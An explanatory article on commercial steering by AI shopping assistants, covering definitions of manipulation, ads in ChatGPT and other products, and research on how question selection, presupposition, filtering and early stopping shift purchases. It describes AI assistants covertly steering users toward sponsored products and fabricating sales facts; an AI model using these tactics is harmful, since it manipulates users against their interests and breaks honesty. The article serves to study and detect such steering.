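# Commercial steering in multi-turn conversations with AI models, and how to detect it

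## What commercial steering in a conversation is, and where it can now occur

Commercial steering in a conversation occurs when an AI language model's commercial goal changes what the user chooses. It can happen wherever such a model helps someone decide what to buy. The model can steer the user without making false statements or applying pressure, just by choosing what to ask, in what order, and when to stop asking and name a product.

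In an invented example, a woman asks an online shop's chat assistant for a vacuum cleaner for a small flat, for about $150. The assistant asks whether she has pets, and she mentions her cat. It asks whether the cat's hair gets onto the sofa as well as the floor, and she says it does. It asks whether a cord would annoy her in tight rooms, and she supposes it would. The assistant then recommends a cordless model with a motorised brush for upholstery. The maker of this model pays the shop for every sale the assistant brings in. The assistant correctly says that the model costs $290 and that the shop's cheaper machines have cords, and the woman buys it.

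A good human salesperson could have sent all of those messages. But the AI never asked the customer whether $150 was a firm limit or whether she had anywhere to charge a battery, and either question might have led her to a $140 corded machine with a hair attachment. By the time the price came up, she had agreed, one answer at a time, to a description that only one product in the shop fitted. The chat record still doesn't prove that the AI steered her, since cat hair on sofas is a real problem and an assistant with no stake in the sale might have asked the same three questions.

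A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The trajectory is the whole conversation, from the first message to the user's decision. The conversion is the outcome the business wants: a purchase in this case, a sign-up or a click in others. The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is the business that deploys it (here, the shop) and writes the system prompt, a set of instructions to the model that the user normally does not see. The sponsor pays to have its product favoured. An auditor is anyone who tests the deployed model from outside, often without seeing the system prompt. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

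Whether the assistant steered this particular shopper depends on what she would have bought from the same assistant without the commercial goal, and nobody can observe that. Across many shoppers the comparison becomes possible. Let P₁ be the share who end at the sponsor's product when the model has the goal, and P₀ the share who end there when it does not, with everything else equal. The steering effect is then

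P₁ − P₀

If 60 in 100 shoppers choose the sponsor's product with the goal and 35 in 100 choose it without the goal, the effect is 25 percentage points. At least a quarter of the shoppers choose differently because of the goal, though nobody can tell which ones.

On this definition, a model that honestly recommends a sponsor's product it would have recommended anyway has not steered anyone. A labelled advertisement beneath the reply may well change what people buy, but shoppers can see that someone paid for it, and it doesn't change the model's own questions and answers. Open sales talk is harder to classify. An agent that introduces itself as the seller's agent has a commercial goal and, if it is effective, changes what people choose, so the comparison above would show an effect. However, the user knows that it works for the seller and can discount its advice as she would a car dealer's.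 Hidden steering, where she takes the model for a neutral adviser, is more worrying.

### Manipulation without proof of intent

Researchers mostly discuss hidden steering under the term "manipulation". *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from them. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues divide manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

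A system has an incentive for some behaviour, in their sense, if the behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. They make this precise with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows join the system's decisions, the variables those decisions affect and the quantity that training maximises. The system has an incentive to control a variable when a path runs from its decision through that variable to the reward. For a model trained on completed sales, the path runs from the question, through the shopper's idea of what she needs, to what she buys. The model may not exploit this path if training is too brief or the data too limited. Carroll and colleagues point out that optimising over a long horizon gives a system more opportunities to manipulate. A ten-turn conversation offers more such opportunities than a single reply.

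Intent is meant to identify the systems that reliably act on such incentives. A system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose counting an action as intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and could expect no better result from any of them according to its own world model and utility function.

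Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. When a person knows about the influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if not. They leave open exactly what a person must be unaware of. The cat owner may know that the assistant belongs to the shop but not see that the order of the questions ruled out the cheap machine. Asking her afterwards whether something influenced her is a poor test, since people tend to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns of cases where relying on it backfires.

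Judging harm requires a baseline. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Her state before the conversation is the wrong baseline, because people change their minds anyway, often for good reasons, such as learning that upholstery brushes exist. Someone also has to judge which changes are bad, and measurement can't settle disagreements about that because they are about values.

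None of the four requires a lie. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you from flying and truthfully tells you about recent plane crashes. Checking each message for accuracy would therefore miss much of this steering.

An auditor can leave intent out of the definition. The available tests for intent require the system's world model and utility function, which in a language model are implicit and hard to recover even with full access. An outsider can hope to observe whether the system's choices shift when the goal is present. The main objection is that a definition without intent also includes accidents, since a system that is trying things out may do something covert and harmful once and never again. Repeated testing rules out most of these, because a gap of 25 points over many hundreds of matched conversations is not an accident, whatever went on inside the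 model. Most American state and federal law on deceptive trade practices does not require intent either, although Carroll and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Lauren Willis, add that courts still treat proof of intent as key evidence.

The causal definition has its own limitations. P₁ − P₀ does not measure whether users noticed the steering or were worse off for it; the cat owner may be happy with her vacuum cleaner. The definition also depends on what "without the goal" means. For recommender systems, the software that picks what people see on a video or social media site, Carroll and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender means a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. For a shop assistant, the obvious baseline is the same model with the commercial instruction deleted, because that changes only the goal. This baseline is unavailable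 if the goal came from training, because there is no instruction to delete.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Most of this was speculative while chatbots were funded by subscriptions. That changed in January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for free users and subscribers to Go, an $8-a-month plan, as Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported. The test began in the United States on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads appear only to logged-in adults, the more expensive plans have none, and free users can opt out if they accept fewer daily messages. Each ad is labelled "sponsored" and kept separate from the answer. OpenAI chooses ads by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads, so someone asking about recipes may see an ad for a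 meal kit.

ChatGPT selects its labeled ads by auction. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), citing OpenAI's documentation, describes a second-price auction weighted by relevance. The runner-up's bid helps set what the winner pays, and a well-matched ad can beat a higher bid. Advertisers can pay per thousand views or per click. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user is looking for across several turns and runs the auctions. The ad system therefore already uses the course of the conversation to select ads, even if it doesn't shape that course.

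ChatGPT's advertising business has grown fast. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations, cites reports of about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. By 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the figure at $1 billion, with ads available in more than 40 countries and over a billion people using ChatGPT each week. In early December, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it had reached $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure projects the pace just after Cyber Monday over a whole year, so it may well overstate annual revenue. In May, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that OpenAI was aiming for $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion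 by 2030.

Advertisers now pay for results closer to the sale. OpenAI states that most campaigns bid per click or optimise their bids for an outcome, and that advertisers rely on its Pixel and Conversions API, which report what people did after seeing an ad. It also tells advertisers that ChatGPT helps users frame a decision and set criteria, which is the stage that decided the outcome of the vacuum cleaner conversation.

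OpenAI says that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. If so, the company has a commercial incentive but the model has none in Carroll and colleagues' sense, because advertising revenue is not part of its training reward. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users cannot audit whether someone has tweaked the answers to favour a product, because they have no access to the training data or fine-tuning (the later rounds of training that shape a model's behaviour). OpenAI has changed its ad rules more than its promise about the answers. In February it kept ads away from health, mental health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance ads, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes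 to the rules since March.

The best outside evidence so far concerns who sees the ads, which Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, published by the Brookings Institution. With Ro Encarnación, they had run more than 127,000 conversations through 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the team collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, and that accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get them. Each additional $1,000 of median household income was associated with about 2% lower odds of receiving an ad, or roughly 18% lower odds over $10,000. Race had no statistically significant effect, though the researchers caution that the sample was too small to settle the matter. They could not say why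 income mattered, and the finding does not prove that OpenAI targets poorer users. They did find the ads clearly separated from the model's text, which supports OpenAI's account of the layout, but a count of ads cannot show whether the text itself had changed.

### Sponsored Agents

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that, according to OpenAI, users tell the agent what they care about, ask it further questions, and click through to the sponsor's site when they are ready to proceed. The conversation is labelled and separate from both ChatGPT's independent answers and the chat in which the ad appeared. Only selected advertisers in the United States are taking part. MarTech's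 *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* had earlier described an agent that answers questions, recommends products and collects possible customers' contact details.

This is open sales talk, and neither the agents nor the labelled ads are evidence of hidden steering, but they do show who has an incentive to steer. With a Sponsored Agent, a business pays for the whole exchange and so has a reason to care which questions lead to a sale. The label discloses the sponsor, but a user who reads it still cannot tell which questions are meant to help her rather than the seller.

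### What other companies do

Google put ads into AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by December of that year, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. In January 2026, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its chatbot, Gemini, Fortune reported. Around the end of March, Search Engine Land (2026) found no ads in Gemini but noted that Google had not ruled them out. According to the May 2026 survey of official policies in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Microsoft runs paid ads and keeps them separate from the model's response.

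By contrast, according to the same survey, Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on responses and no product placements that the user did not ask for.

The selling agent on Meta's platforms predates OpenAI's. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* describes a format from the advertising firm Smartly in which clicking on an ad opens a chat with a shopping agent that tailors its recommendations. Smartly claims five times the sales of Meta's basic ads, but this is a vendor's figure for the whole format and doesn't show how much of any gain comes from the agent's questions. Amazon runs a shopping assistant inside a store where it also sells advertising to the brands sold there, so it profits from both the sale and the ad. Some companies have sold suggested follow-up questions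 as advertising space.

A promise a company makes about its own chatbot does not necessarily bind the businesses that license its model. A retailer or travel site that builds an assistant on that model writes its own system prompt. If the prompt favours one brand, the customer may see no sponsored box or label, only the assistant's questions, such as whether she has a cat.

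## How a sequence of questions can change what a person buys

An honest assistant asks questions to find out what the customer wants. Its best next question is the one whose answer will probably be most informative, and it should stop asking when further answers would hardly change its advice. Researchers have built systems that work this way, and a seller's questions can be compared with the ones these systems ask.

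### Honest questioning

Let θ stand for what the customer wants, x for a question and y for her answer. The assistant's uncertainty about θ is the entropy H, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a question is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty left after it:

EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − E[H[p(θ | y, x)]]

The average runs over the answers she might give, weighted by how likely each one is. An equivalent form is easier to compute:

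EIG(x) = H[p(y | x)] − E[H[p(y | θ, x)]]

In this form, a question scores well if the assistant can't predict the customer's answer now but could if it knew her tastes. "Do you want a vacuum cleaner that works well?" scores zero because everyone says yes. "Is $150 a firm limit?" scores high if about half of customers would say yes.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models. At each turn, the model lists hypotheses about what the user has in mind and discards any that contradict earlier answers. It then drafts several questions, estimates the information gain of each, and asks the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's example, a game of Twenty Questions about a famous person, "Is this person European?" gains about 0.80 bits, because it splits the candidates evenly and each candidate has a clear answer. "Does this person prefer thrash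 metal over death metal?" gains 0.01 bits, because the answer would be uncertain even if the model knew who the person was. The method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with prompting the model to ask good questions.

The same quantity also gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) infers people's values from survey answers and stops when the best remaining question is expected to provide only a small fraction of the information expected from the first. On the World Values Survey, the system stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and kept 94% of the improvement in prediction that a full set of answers would bring. Two questions alone gave 70%. The study covered values rather than shopping, but it suggests that an honest assistant may also ask few questions, so a short conversation is not evidence of steering.

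*Ask to Be Sure* (Bai, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, trained a small model to recommend films. At each point in the conversation, the model drew up several lists of recommendations, and it was rewarded for asking a question if the lists varied less after the user answered. In tests with simulated users on one dataset, the share of conversations in which the model found the right film rose from about 22% to 28%, and the conversations took slightly fewer turns.

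This reward measures how certain the assistant is about what to recommend. Bai and colleagues see a practical advantage in not needing a record of what the user really wanted. But the reward would also rise if the assistant persuaded a customer to choose one product, because the assistant would then be more certain of its recommendation. Certainty and accuracy rose together in Bai and colleagues' tests, as one would expect when each simulated user follows a reference conversation and has no stake in being persuaded.

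### Replacing information with the probability of a sale

Now give the assistant a different objective. It has a sponsored product, A, and scores each question by the chance that the customer ends up buying A:

S(x) = E[P(buys A | y, x)]

Some questions keep their rank under this score, since a seller also needs to know whether the customer has a cat. "Is $150 a firm limit?" is very informative, but it ranks lower if the sponsored vacuum cleaner costs $290, because half of the likely answers would rule out the sale. A question that teaches the assistant nothing can become worth asking if it makes the customer more likely to buy. The stopping rule also changes, because the assistant no longer gains by learning more once A is ahead. A business could write this objective into a prompt, or a model could learn it by training on sales.

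In *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025), from Google Research and Purdue University, work out a version of this objective for an advertising platform. They stress that the paper is theoretical and describes no company's plans. In their running example, someone asks about running shoes and is equally likely to be a beginner or an experienced runner, on trails or on roads. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and earns $50 per sale. Its chance of a sale is 90% with an experienced trail runner, 30% with a beginner on trails, and zero with road runners. The other sells road shoes for beginners and earns $30 per sale. Its chance of a sale is 80% with a beginner on roads, 40% with an experienced road runner, and zero with trail runners. The platform may ask the user one question before it sells the ad space, and it picks the question that gives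 the ad the highest expected value.

Asking a runner about trails has an expected value of $24. If the runner says yes, the trail advertiser's expected earnings are $30, and if not, the road advertiser's are $18. Asking whether the runner is a beginner would be worth $17.25 on the same numbers. Each question reveals exactly one bit about the runner, so an assistant choosing questions only for information would be indifferent between them, but the advertising platform would always ask about trails.

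This example contains no manipulation, and the trail runner probably gets better shoes. The user's needs are fixed, and a question only reveals them. But in the auction that Bhawalkar and colleagues favour, an advertiser pays extra for the influence its bid had on which question the platform asked.

### Asking about the attribute on which the sponsor wins

A seller whose product looks better than its rivals but costs more can ask, "How important is it that it looks good in your living room?" The question can change how much the customer cares about looks, or it can give the assistant a one-sided picture of her preferences without changing them.

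*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested whether a selective question can produce a lopsided picture of a user's preferences. It appears to be the only experiment so far that varies just the question a commercial AI model asks. Each case had two products scored on three attributes, and a simulated user with fixed, private weights for those attributes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote one question comparing two of the attributes, and the simulated user answered honestly. The same model then chose a product in a fresh session, with no information about the sponsor.

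Li compared three instructions for the model that wrote the questions. With a neutral instruction, the sponsored product won in 16 of 40 cases (40%). The second instruction said that the platform would benefit from one product but that the model should remain helpful. The share stayed at 40%, and the model asked about both attributes that separated the products in 39 of the 40 cases. The third instruction was to ask about the sponsored product's strongest attribute and leave out the rival's, and the sponsored product then won in 70% of cases. Compared with the neutral instruction, the third left 12 simulated users with a worse product and none with a better one, while 28 got the same.

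A headphone example from Li's pilot cases shows how an honest answer can mislead. Pair A scores 9 on the first attribute, 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life, while pair B scores 4, 10 and 6. Two users are asked whether comfort or battery life matters more to them, and both truthfully say comfort. Their conversations are identical and both get B, which suits one of them very well. It suits the other badly, because that user cares most about the first attribute, which nobody asked about.

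The 30-point effect came from an explicit instruction to omit something, and all of Li's product categories share one simple template. The result shows that a single question can steer the outcome even when the final recommendation is unbiased. It doesn't show that a model with a mild commercial incentive would ask such a question, and the model Li tested with that incentive did not. Li also didn't test a sequence of questions or any human shoppers.

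Earlier research tested whether questions also change what people want. In *Preference Construction and Persistence in Digital Marketplaces* (Häubl and Murray, 2003), people shopped online for tents with a recommendation agent that asked about only some of a tent's attributes. Shoppers gave more weight to the attributes the agent asked about. The agent also ranked the tents by those attributes, which could explain the first choice but not why the effect persisted in later choices made without the agent.

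A sequence of questions probably influences people most when they have no settled preference. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that shopping agents should help people form preferences as well as ask about the ones they already have. In its study, participants imagined buying a sweater and went through ten features, such as the neckline. For each feature they could answer, ask for examples, ask for an explanation, or say they didn't care. The study counted an answer written after an example or explanation as a preference formed on the spot. Examples and explanations are useful to someone who has never thought about necklines, but whoever picks the examples also influences the preference.

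### An example with two products

An invented example shows how much such shifts could matter. Product A has a sponsor and scores 4 on price, 6 on durability and 9 on design, where a high price score means good value. Product B scores 8, 7 and 5. The customer values each product at the weighted mean of its scores. Her chance of choosing A is logistic in the difference:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

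She starts with equal weights on all the attributes. Each question multiplies the weight of the attribute it is about by 1.5, and then the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

| Questions asked | Weights on price, durability, design | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33%, 33%, 33% | 42% |
| One on design | 29%, 29%, 43% | 57% |
| Two on design | 24%, 24%, 53% | 72% |
| One on design, one on price | 37.5%, 25%, 37.5% | 44% |
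| One on each attribute | 33%, 33%, 33% | 42% |
| Two on price | 53%, 24%, 24% | 20% |

With equal weights, A is worth 6.33 and B 6.67. Two questions about design raise A to 7.12 and lower B to 6.18. A's share rises from 42% to 72%, although neither product has changed and the assistant has said nothing about either. The steering effect is 30 percentage points if an assistant with no commercial goal would have asked about each attribute once, and 52 points if it would have asked about price twice.

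In this model, the effect of the questions depends on which attributes the assistant asks about, how often it asks about each, and when it stops. The order of a fixed set of questions makes no difference, because multiplying in any order gives the same weights. Asking one question about each attribute has no net effect.

The result assumes that a question raises an attribute's weight and that the increase lasts until the purchase. It also depends heavily on the size of the increase. With a multiplier of 1.1 instead of 1.5, two design questions raise A to only 49%, and two price questions lower it to only 36%. With a multiplier of 1, questions have no effect and A stays at 42%. The tent experiment supports the direction of the effect, but the 1.5 multiplier is made up, and a real value would vary with the customer and the product.

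In the model, her answers also have no effect. A question about design raises the weight she gives it even if she replies that she doesn't care about looks, which is hard to believe of a real person. In a more realistic model, that answer could lower the weight, so a seller would have reason to ask about design only when expecting a favourable reply.

### Questions that presuppose a purchase

"Which colour would you like it in?" assumes that the customer is buying. She can say she hasn't decided, but that interrupts the conversation, and naming a colour is easier.

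The classic evidence on presupposition comes from eyewitness memory. In *Eyewitness Testimony* (1975), Loftus and Zanni showed students a film of a car accident and asked about things that were not in it. Of the students asked whether they had seen "the" broken headlight, 15% said yes, compared with 7% of those asked about "a" broken headlight. The word "the" implied that the headlight existed. The wording affected what people reported seeing, which is different from agreeing to spend $290, and a customer who dislikes the assumption in a question may leave.

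### Early filters that remove rivals

A question that sounds courteous, such as "Shall I leave out anything with a cord?", can remove most of the options before the customer compares them. If only two of a shop's ten vacuum cleaners are cordless, answering yes removes the other eight, perhaps including every one within the customer's budget.

*Elimination by Aspects* (Tversky, 1972) describes how people faced with many options often pick a feature, drop everything that lacks it, and move on to another feature. This saves effort, but the outcome can depend on which feature comes first, because an option that is excellent overall may be dropped at the start for one small fault. In a conversation, the assistant can choose that first feature instead of the buyer.

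In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Plott and Levine describe designing the agenda for a real flying club that was choosing its fleet of aircraft. The club chose the fleet they had aimed for. This shows that the order of questions can change a large purchase, even among people who know the subject well. Because the case involved a committee voting on successive questions, it doesn't give an effect size for a single shopper.

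Honest designers also recommend starting with broad questions and narrowing down. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a Google model to ask "funnel" questions about films, starting with genre and moving on to details such as favourite directors. They removed details from complete user profiles, from the most specific to the most general, and trained the model to ask for them in reverse order. Funnel questions are easy to answer, and nothing about the method favours a sponsor. A seller's filter also narrows the choices step by step, but its first question is about a feature of the sponsored product.

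### Small agreements that lead to larger ones

An assistant can ask several questions that are easy to say yes to before it asks for the sale. When selling a vacuum cleaner, it might ask, "You'd want something that gets the hair off the sofa, wouldn't you?", then "And light enough to carry?", and finally "Then shall I put the cordless one in your basket?" Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. The usual explanation is that people who have agreed once begin to see themselves as someone who agrees, or want to appear consistent.

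In the original experiment, reported in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser telephoned housewives in California and asked them a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later they asked these women, and others they had not called before, to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list all their household products. Of the women who had answered the earlier questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call. Each group had only 36 women.

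Later work found a much smaller effect. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman et al., 1983) combined 120 experimental groups and found a weak effect overall, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite effect. The average correlation across such reviews is around 0.1, roughly equivalent to 55% of people agreeing instead of 45%. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) found that the technique works better when the request serves a good cause than when it serves the person asking, so a shop should expect a smaller effect than the average.

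Chatbots can use the technique too. *AI-based Chatbots in Customer Service and Their Effects on User Compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2021) found that people were more willing to give a company feedback after first agreeing to a smaller request from its chatbot. Giving feedback takes time but no money, so the finding is weak evidence that the technique works for expensive purchases.

A conversation about a vacuum cleaner also differs from most of these experiments because the small agreements are about the product itself. After agreeing three times, the customer has described the machine the assistant is promoting. She may then accept the recommendation more because it matches what she said than because she wants to be consistent.

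### Asking about intentions

Asking people whether they will do something changes whether they do it, which researchers call the question-behaviour effect. An assistant that asks a user whether they think they'll replace an old product this month can make the purchase more likely, even if it ignores the answer. The question may bring the action to mind, or people may feel uneasy when they don't do what they predicted.

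The best-known commercial study, *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (1993) by Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, used survey data on more than 40,000 households. Asking people once whether they intended to buy a car raised the share who bought one in the following six months from 2.4% to 3.3%. Repeated questions made people with little intention of buying even less likely to buy, so an assistant that keeps asking may lose sales.

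Asking people whether they will do something makes them slightly more likely to do it, on average. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood and colleagues, 2016) estimated the effect at 0.24 standard deviations across 116 published tests. *The Question-Behaviour Effect* (Wilding and colleagues, 2016) estimated it at 0.14. A review of randomised health trials by Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found an effect of 0.09 and warned of bias in the published literature. If half of people would do something anyway, these estimates mean that between about 54% and 60% would do it after being asked.

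Some of the most striking results have not been replicated. Greenwald and colleagues reported in 1987 that asking students whether they would vote raised their turnout by about 25 percentage points. Smith, Gerber and Orlich tested this on a larger sample of voters in *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout* (2003) and found no effect. The lower estimates are safer to rely on, but a business with millions of conversations could still profit from an effect of one or two percentage points that no single customer would notice.

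### Drawing out a worry to use later

An assistant might ask, "What happens if the battery dies halfway through the living room?" The customer imagines it and says that would be annoying. Several turns later, the assistant recommends the more expensive model with a spare battery, and the customer has already given a reason to buy it.

Sales trainers openly teach sellers to influence buyers through questions. In *SPIN Selling* (1988), Neil Rackham drew on observations of about 35,000 sales calls and advised sellers to ask "implication questions", which make the buyer spell out the consequences of a problem. He found that successful calls contained more of these questions. This correlation comes from a firm that sells sales training, and buyers who already had a serious problem may have both prompted more questions about it and been more likely to buy.

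There is better evidence on frightening messages. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples and found that fear raised people's agreement with a message, their intentions and their behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was stronger when the message also told people what they could do about the danger, as a product recommendation does. Most of this research concerns health, and the fear came from a statement, so we can only guess how a question about batteries would affect a customer. A question may work better because the worry is the customer's own, or worse because she can answer that the problem wouldn't bother her.

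Service and steering are especially hard to tell apart here. A customer in a large house does need to know that the battery might run out. A fair assistant would mention this whichever product was sponsored, and would also ask whether she minds a cord. A seller can use worries about money or health to influence a customer much more than worries about an empty battery.

### Stopping once the favoured product leads

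An assistant that is trying to sell a particular product can stop asking questions and say "I think I've got just the thing for you" when the person's answers so far favor that product. An honest assistant would keep asking until there was little left to learn about what the person needs.

The two-product example shows that an assistant can steer people by choosing when to stop, even if it chooses its questions fairly. Suppose it asks about price, durability and design in random order, each at most once. If it always asks all three questions, A's share is 42%. If it instead stops as soon as A is ahead, the result depends on the order. When design comes first, it stops after that question, with A's share at 57%. When durability comes first and design second, it stops after two questions, with A's share at 53%. In the other cases it asks all three and A's share is 42%. Averaged over the possible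 orders, A's share is 49%, seven points higher than if the assistant always asked all three questions.

Questions may also make the customer less careful with the recommendation that follows. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people who made everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or a car, with an AI assistant. Half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Each person received one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as a smart lock that would take two weeks to install when the deadline was one week.

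People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% for people who had not. They also accepted more of the faulty ones, 52% compared with 39%. They spent less time reading, an average of 55 seconds instead of 81, and were more satisfied, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They were more likely to miss a fault in something the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of those recommendations compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere.

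The cat owner also ended up with a machine that suited her answers but exceeded her budget. In the experiment, the faulty recommendation matched the preferences people had just expressed but did not meet a requirement they could still see on the screen.

The study doesn't completely isolate the effect of the questions. People who answered them got recommendations based on their own preferences, while everyone else got recommendations based on randomly chosen ones, so part of the higher acceptance probably reflects better recommendations. This explains the higher acceptance of faulty recommendations less well, since a lock that arrives too late is wrong for everybody. There was also no sponsor, and nobody spent their own money. No published experiment appears to have varied only a language model's questions, kept the recommendation the same, and counted what human shoppers bought.

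### Selling the next question

Search engines have long suggested queries to their users. According to Bhawalkar and colleagues, most popular search engines prohibit choosing these suggestions based on advertising revenue. They note that Google makes an exception for publishers that show suggested searches on their own pages, who may consider revenue as long as the user's experience comes first.

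Perplexity, an AI search company, was early to sell follow-up questions to advertisers. In November 2024, it announced that it would test ads in the United States, including sponsored follow-up questions and paid media beside the answer, according to TechRound. It promised that advertisers would not influence the content of its answers. The promise did not cover which question a user would see next, and that question largely determines what the next answer is about.

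Perplexity stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025, according to EMARKETER. TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* reported in February 2026 that the company had been phasing out ads since the end of 2025. Search Engine Land's *Perplexity stops testing advertising*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had no plans to bring ads back but could reconsider.

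Amazon's sponsored prompts are AI-generated questions about an advertised product that appear in search results and on product pages. Clicking on one can open a conversation with Amazon's shopping assistant. Amazon Ads announced in *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026) that the format would leave its test phase in the United States on 25 March, after which advertisers would pay per click. Amazon enrols existing campaigns automatically, but advertisers can pause any prompt.

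Amazon has since merged the assistant, then called Rufus, with Alexa+ to form Alexa for Shopping, Search Engine Land reported. Amazon Ads confirms that sponsored prompts run there too. Alexa for Shopping had more than 400 million users in a year, according to Amazon's figure in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). In June, Amazon Ads said in *The new creative advantage* (2026) that from July the prompts would also appear in display ads on other companies' websites, and that clicking one would take the shopper into a conversation with Alexa for Shopping. Amazon says nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a prompt in its stores continue the conversation.

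With these prompts the shopper questions the assistant, whereas with the devices above the assistant questions the shopper, but the influence on the conversation is similar. Amazon's examples include "What hair types is this best for?" and "How long does one bottle typically last?" Amazon draws such questions from the product's own page, the brand's store and campaign data. The questions are reasonable, and the seller has good answers to them. Those sources are unlikely to produce a question about whether a rival's bottle costs less.

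Amazon also shows advertisers the text of each prompt, along with the clicks, sales and orders that followed. An advertiser can then keep the questions that lead to sales and pause the rest.

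## How a model comes to pursue a sale

A language model can come to pursue a sale in three ways. The operator can write the goal into the system prompt. A developer can reward sales during training. Training for something else, such as good ratings from users, can also teach the model to influence people, even if no one asked for that.

### The operator writes the goal into the prompt

The easiest way to give a model a commercial goal is through its prompt. A shop adds a sentence about the brand it wants to sell, and the model can follow it from the next conversation. This works because developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes training a model to follow the system prompt when a user's message conflicts with it, and to give the lowest rank to text that tools return. The researchers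 wanted to stop people from talking a deployed model out of its rules, but the same ranking makes it harder for customers to override a sales instruction they can't see.

A prompt's effect depends on how specific it is. In Li's experiment, only the explicit instruction about what to ask made the sponsored product win more often.

*IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance paper on selling cars by telephone, gives the full text of one sales prompt. A conversion means the customer agrees to add the company as a contact on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. The prompt tells the model to answer the customer's questions before pushing for anything, to ask only one main question per turn, and to tie the invitation to something the customer needs, such as a detailed quote. It allows the model one more attempt after a clear refusal and forbids it from inventing prices or stock.

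General-purpose models sold well when given only a prompt. Wang and colleagues ran three conversations with each of 500 simulated customers. GLM-5.2 got contact details at least once from 85.4% of them, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 83.6%. The ban on inventing facts worked less reliably, with fabrication rates of 3.8% for GLM-5.2 and 26.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Training rewards the sale

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many replies, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Let G_t be the credit that the reply at turn t receives. If training scores each reply separately, the credit is that reply's own score:

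G_t = r_t

If training rewards only a sale at the end of the conversation, at turn T, the credit is

G_t = γ^(T−t) · R

R is the reward for the sale, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that reward reaches earlier replies. The first question in a ten-turn conversation gets 39% of the reward when γ is 0.9 and all of it when γ is 1.

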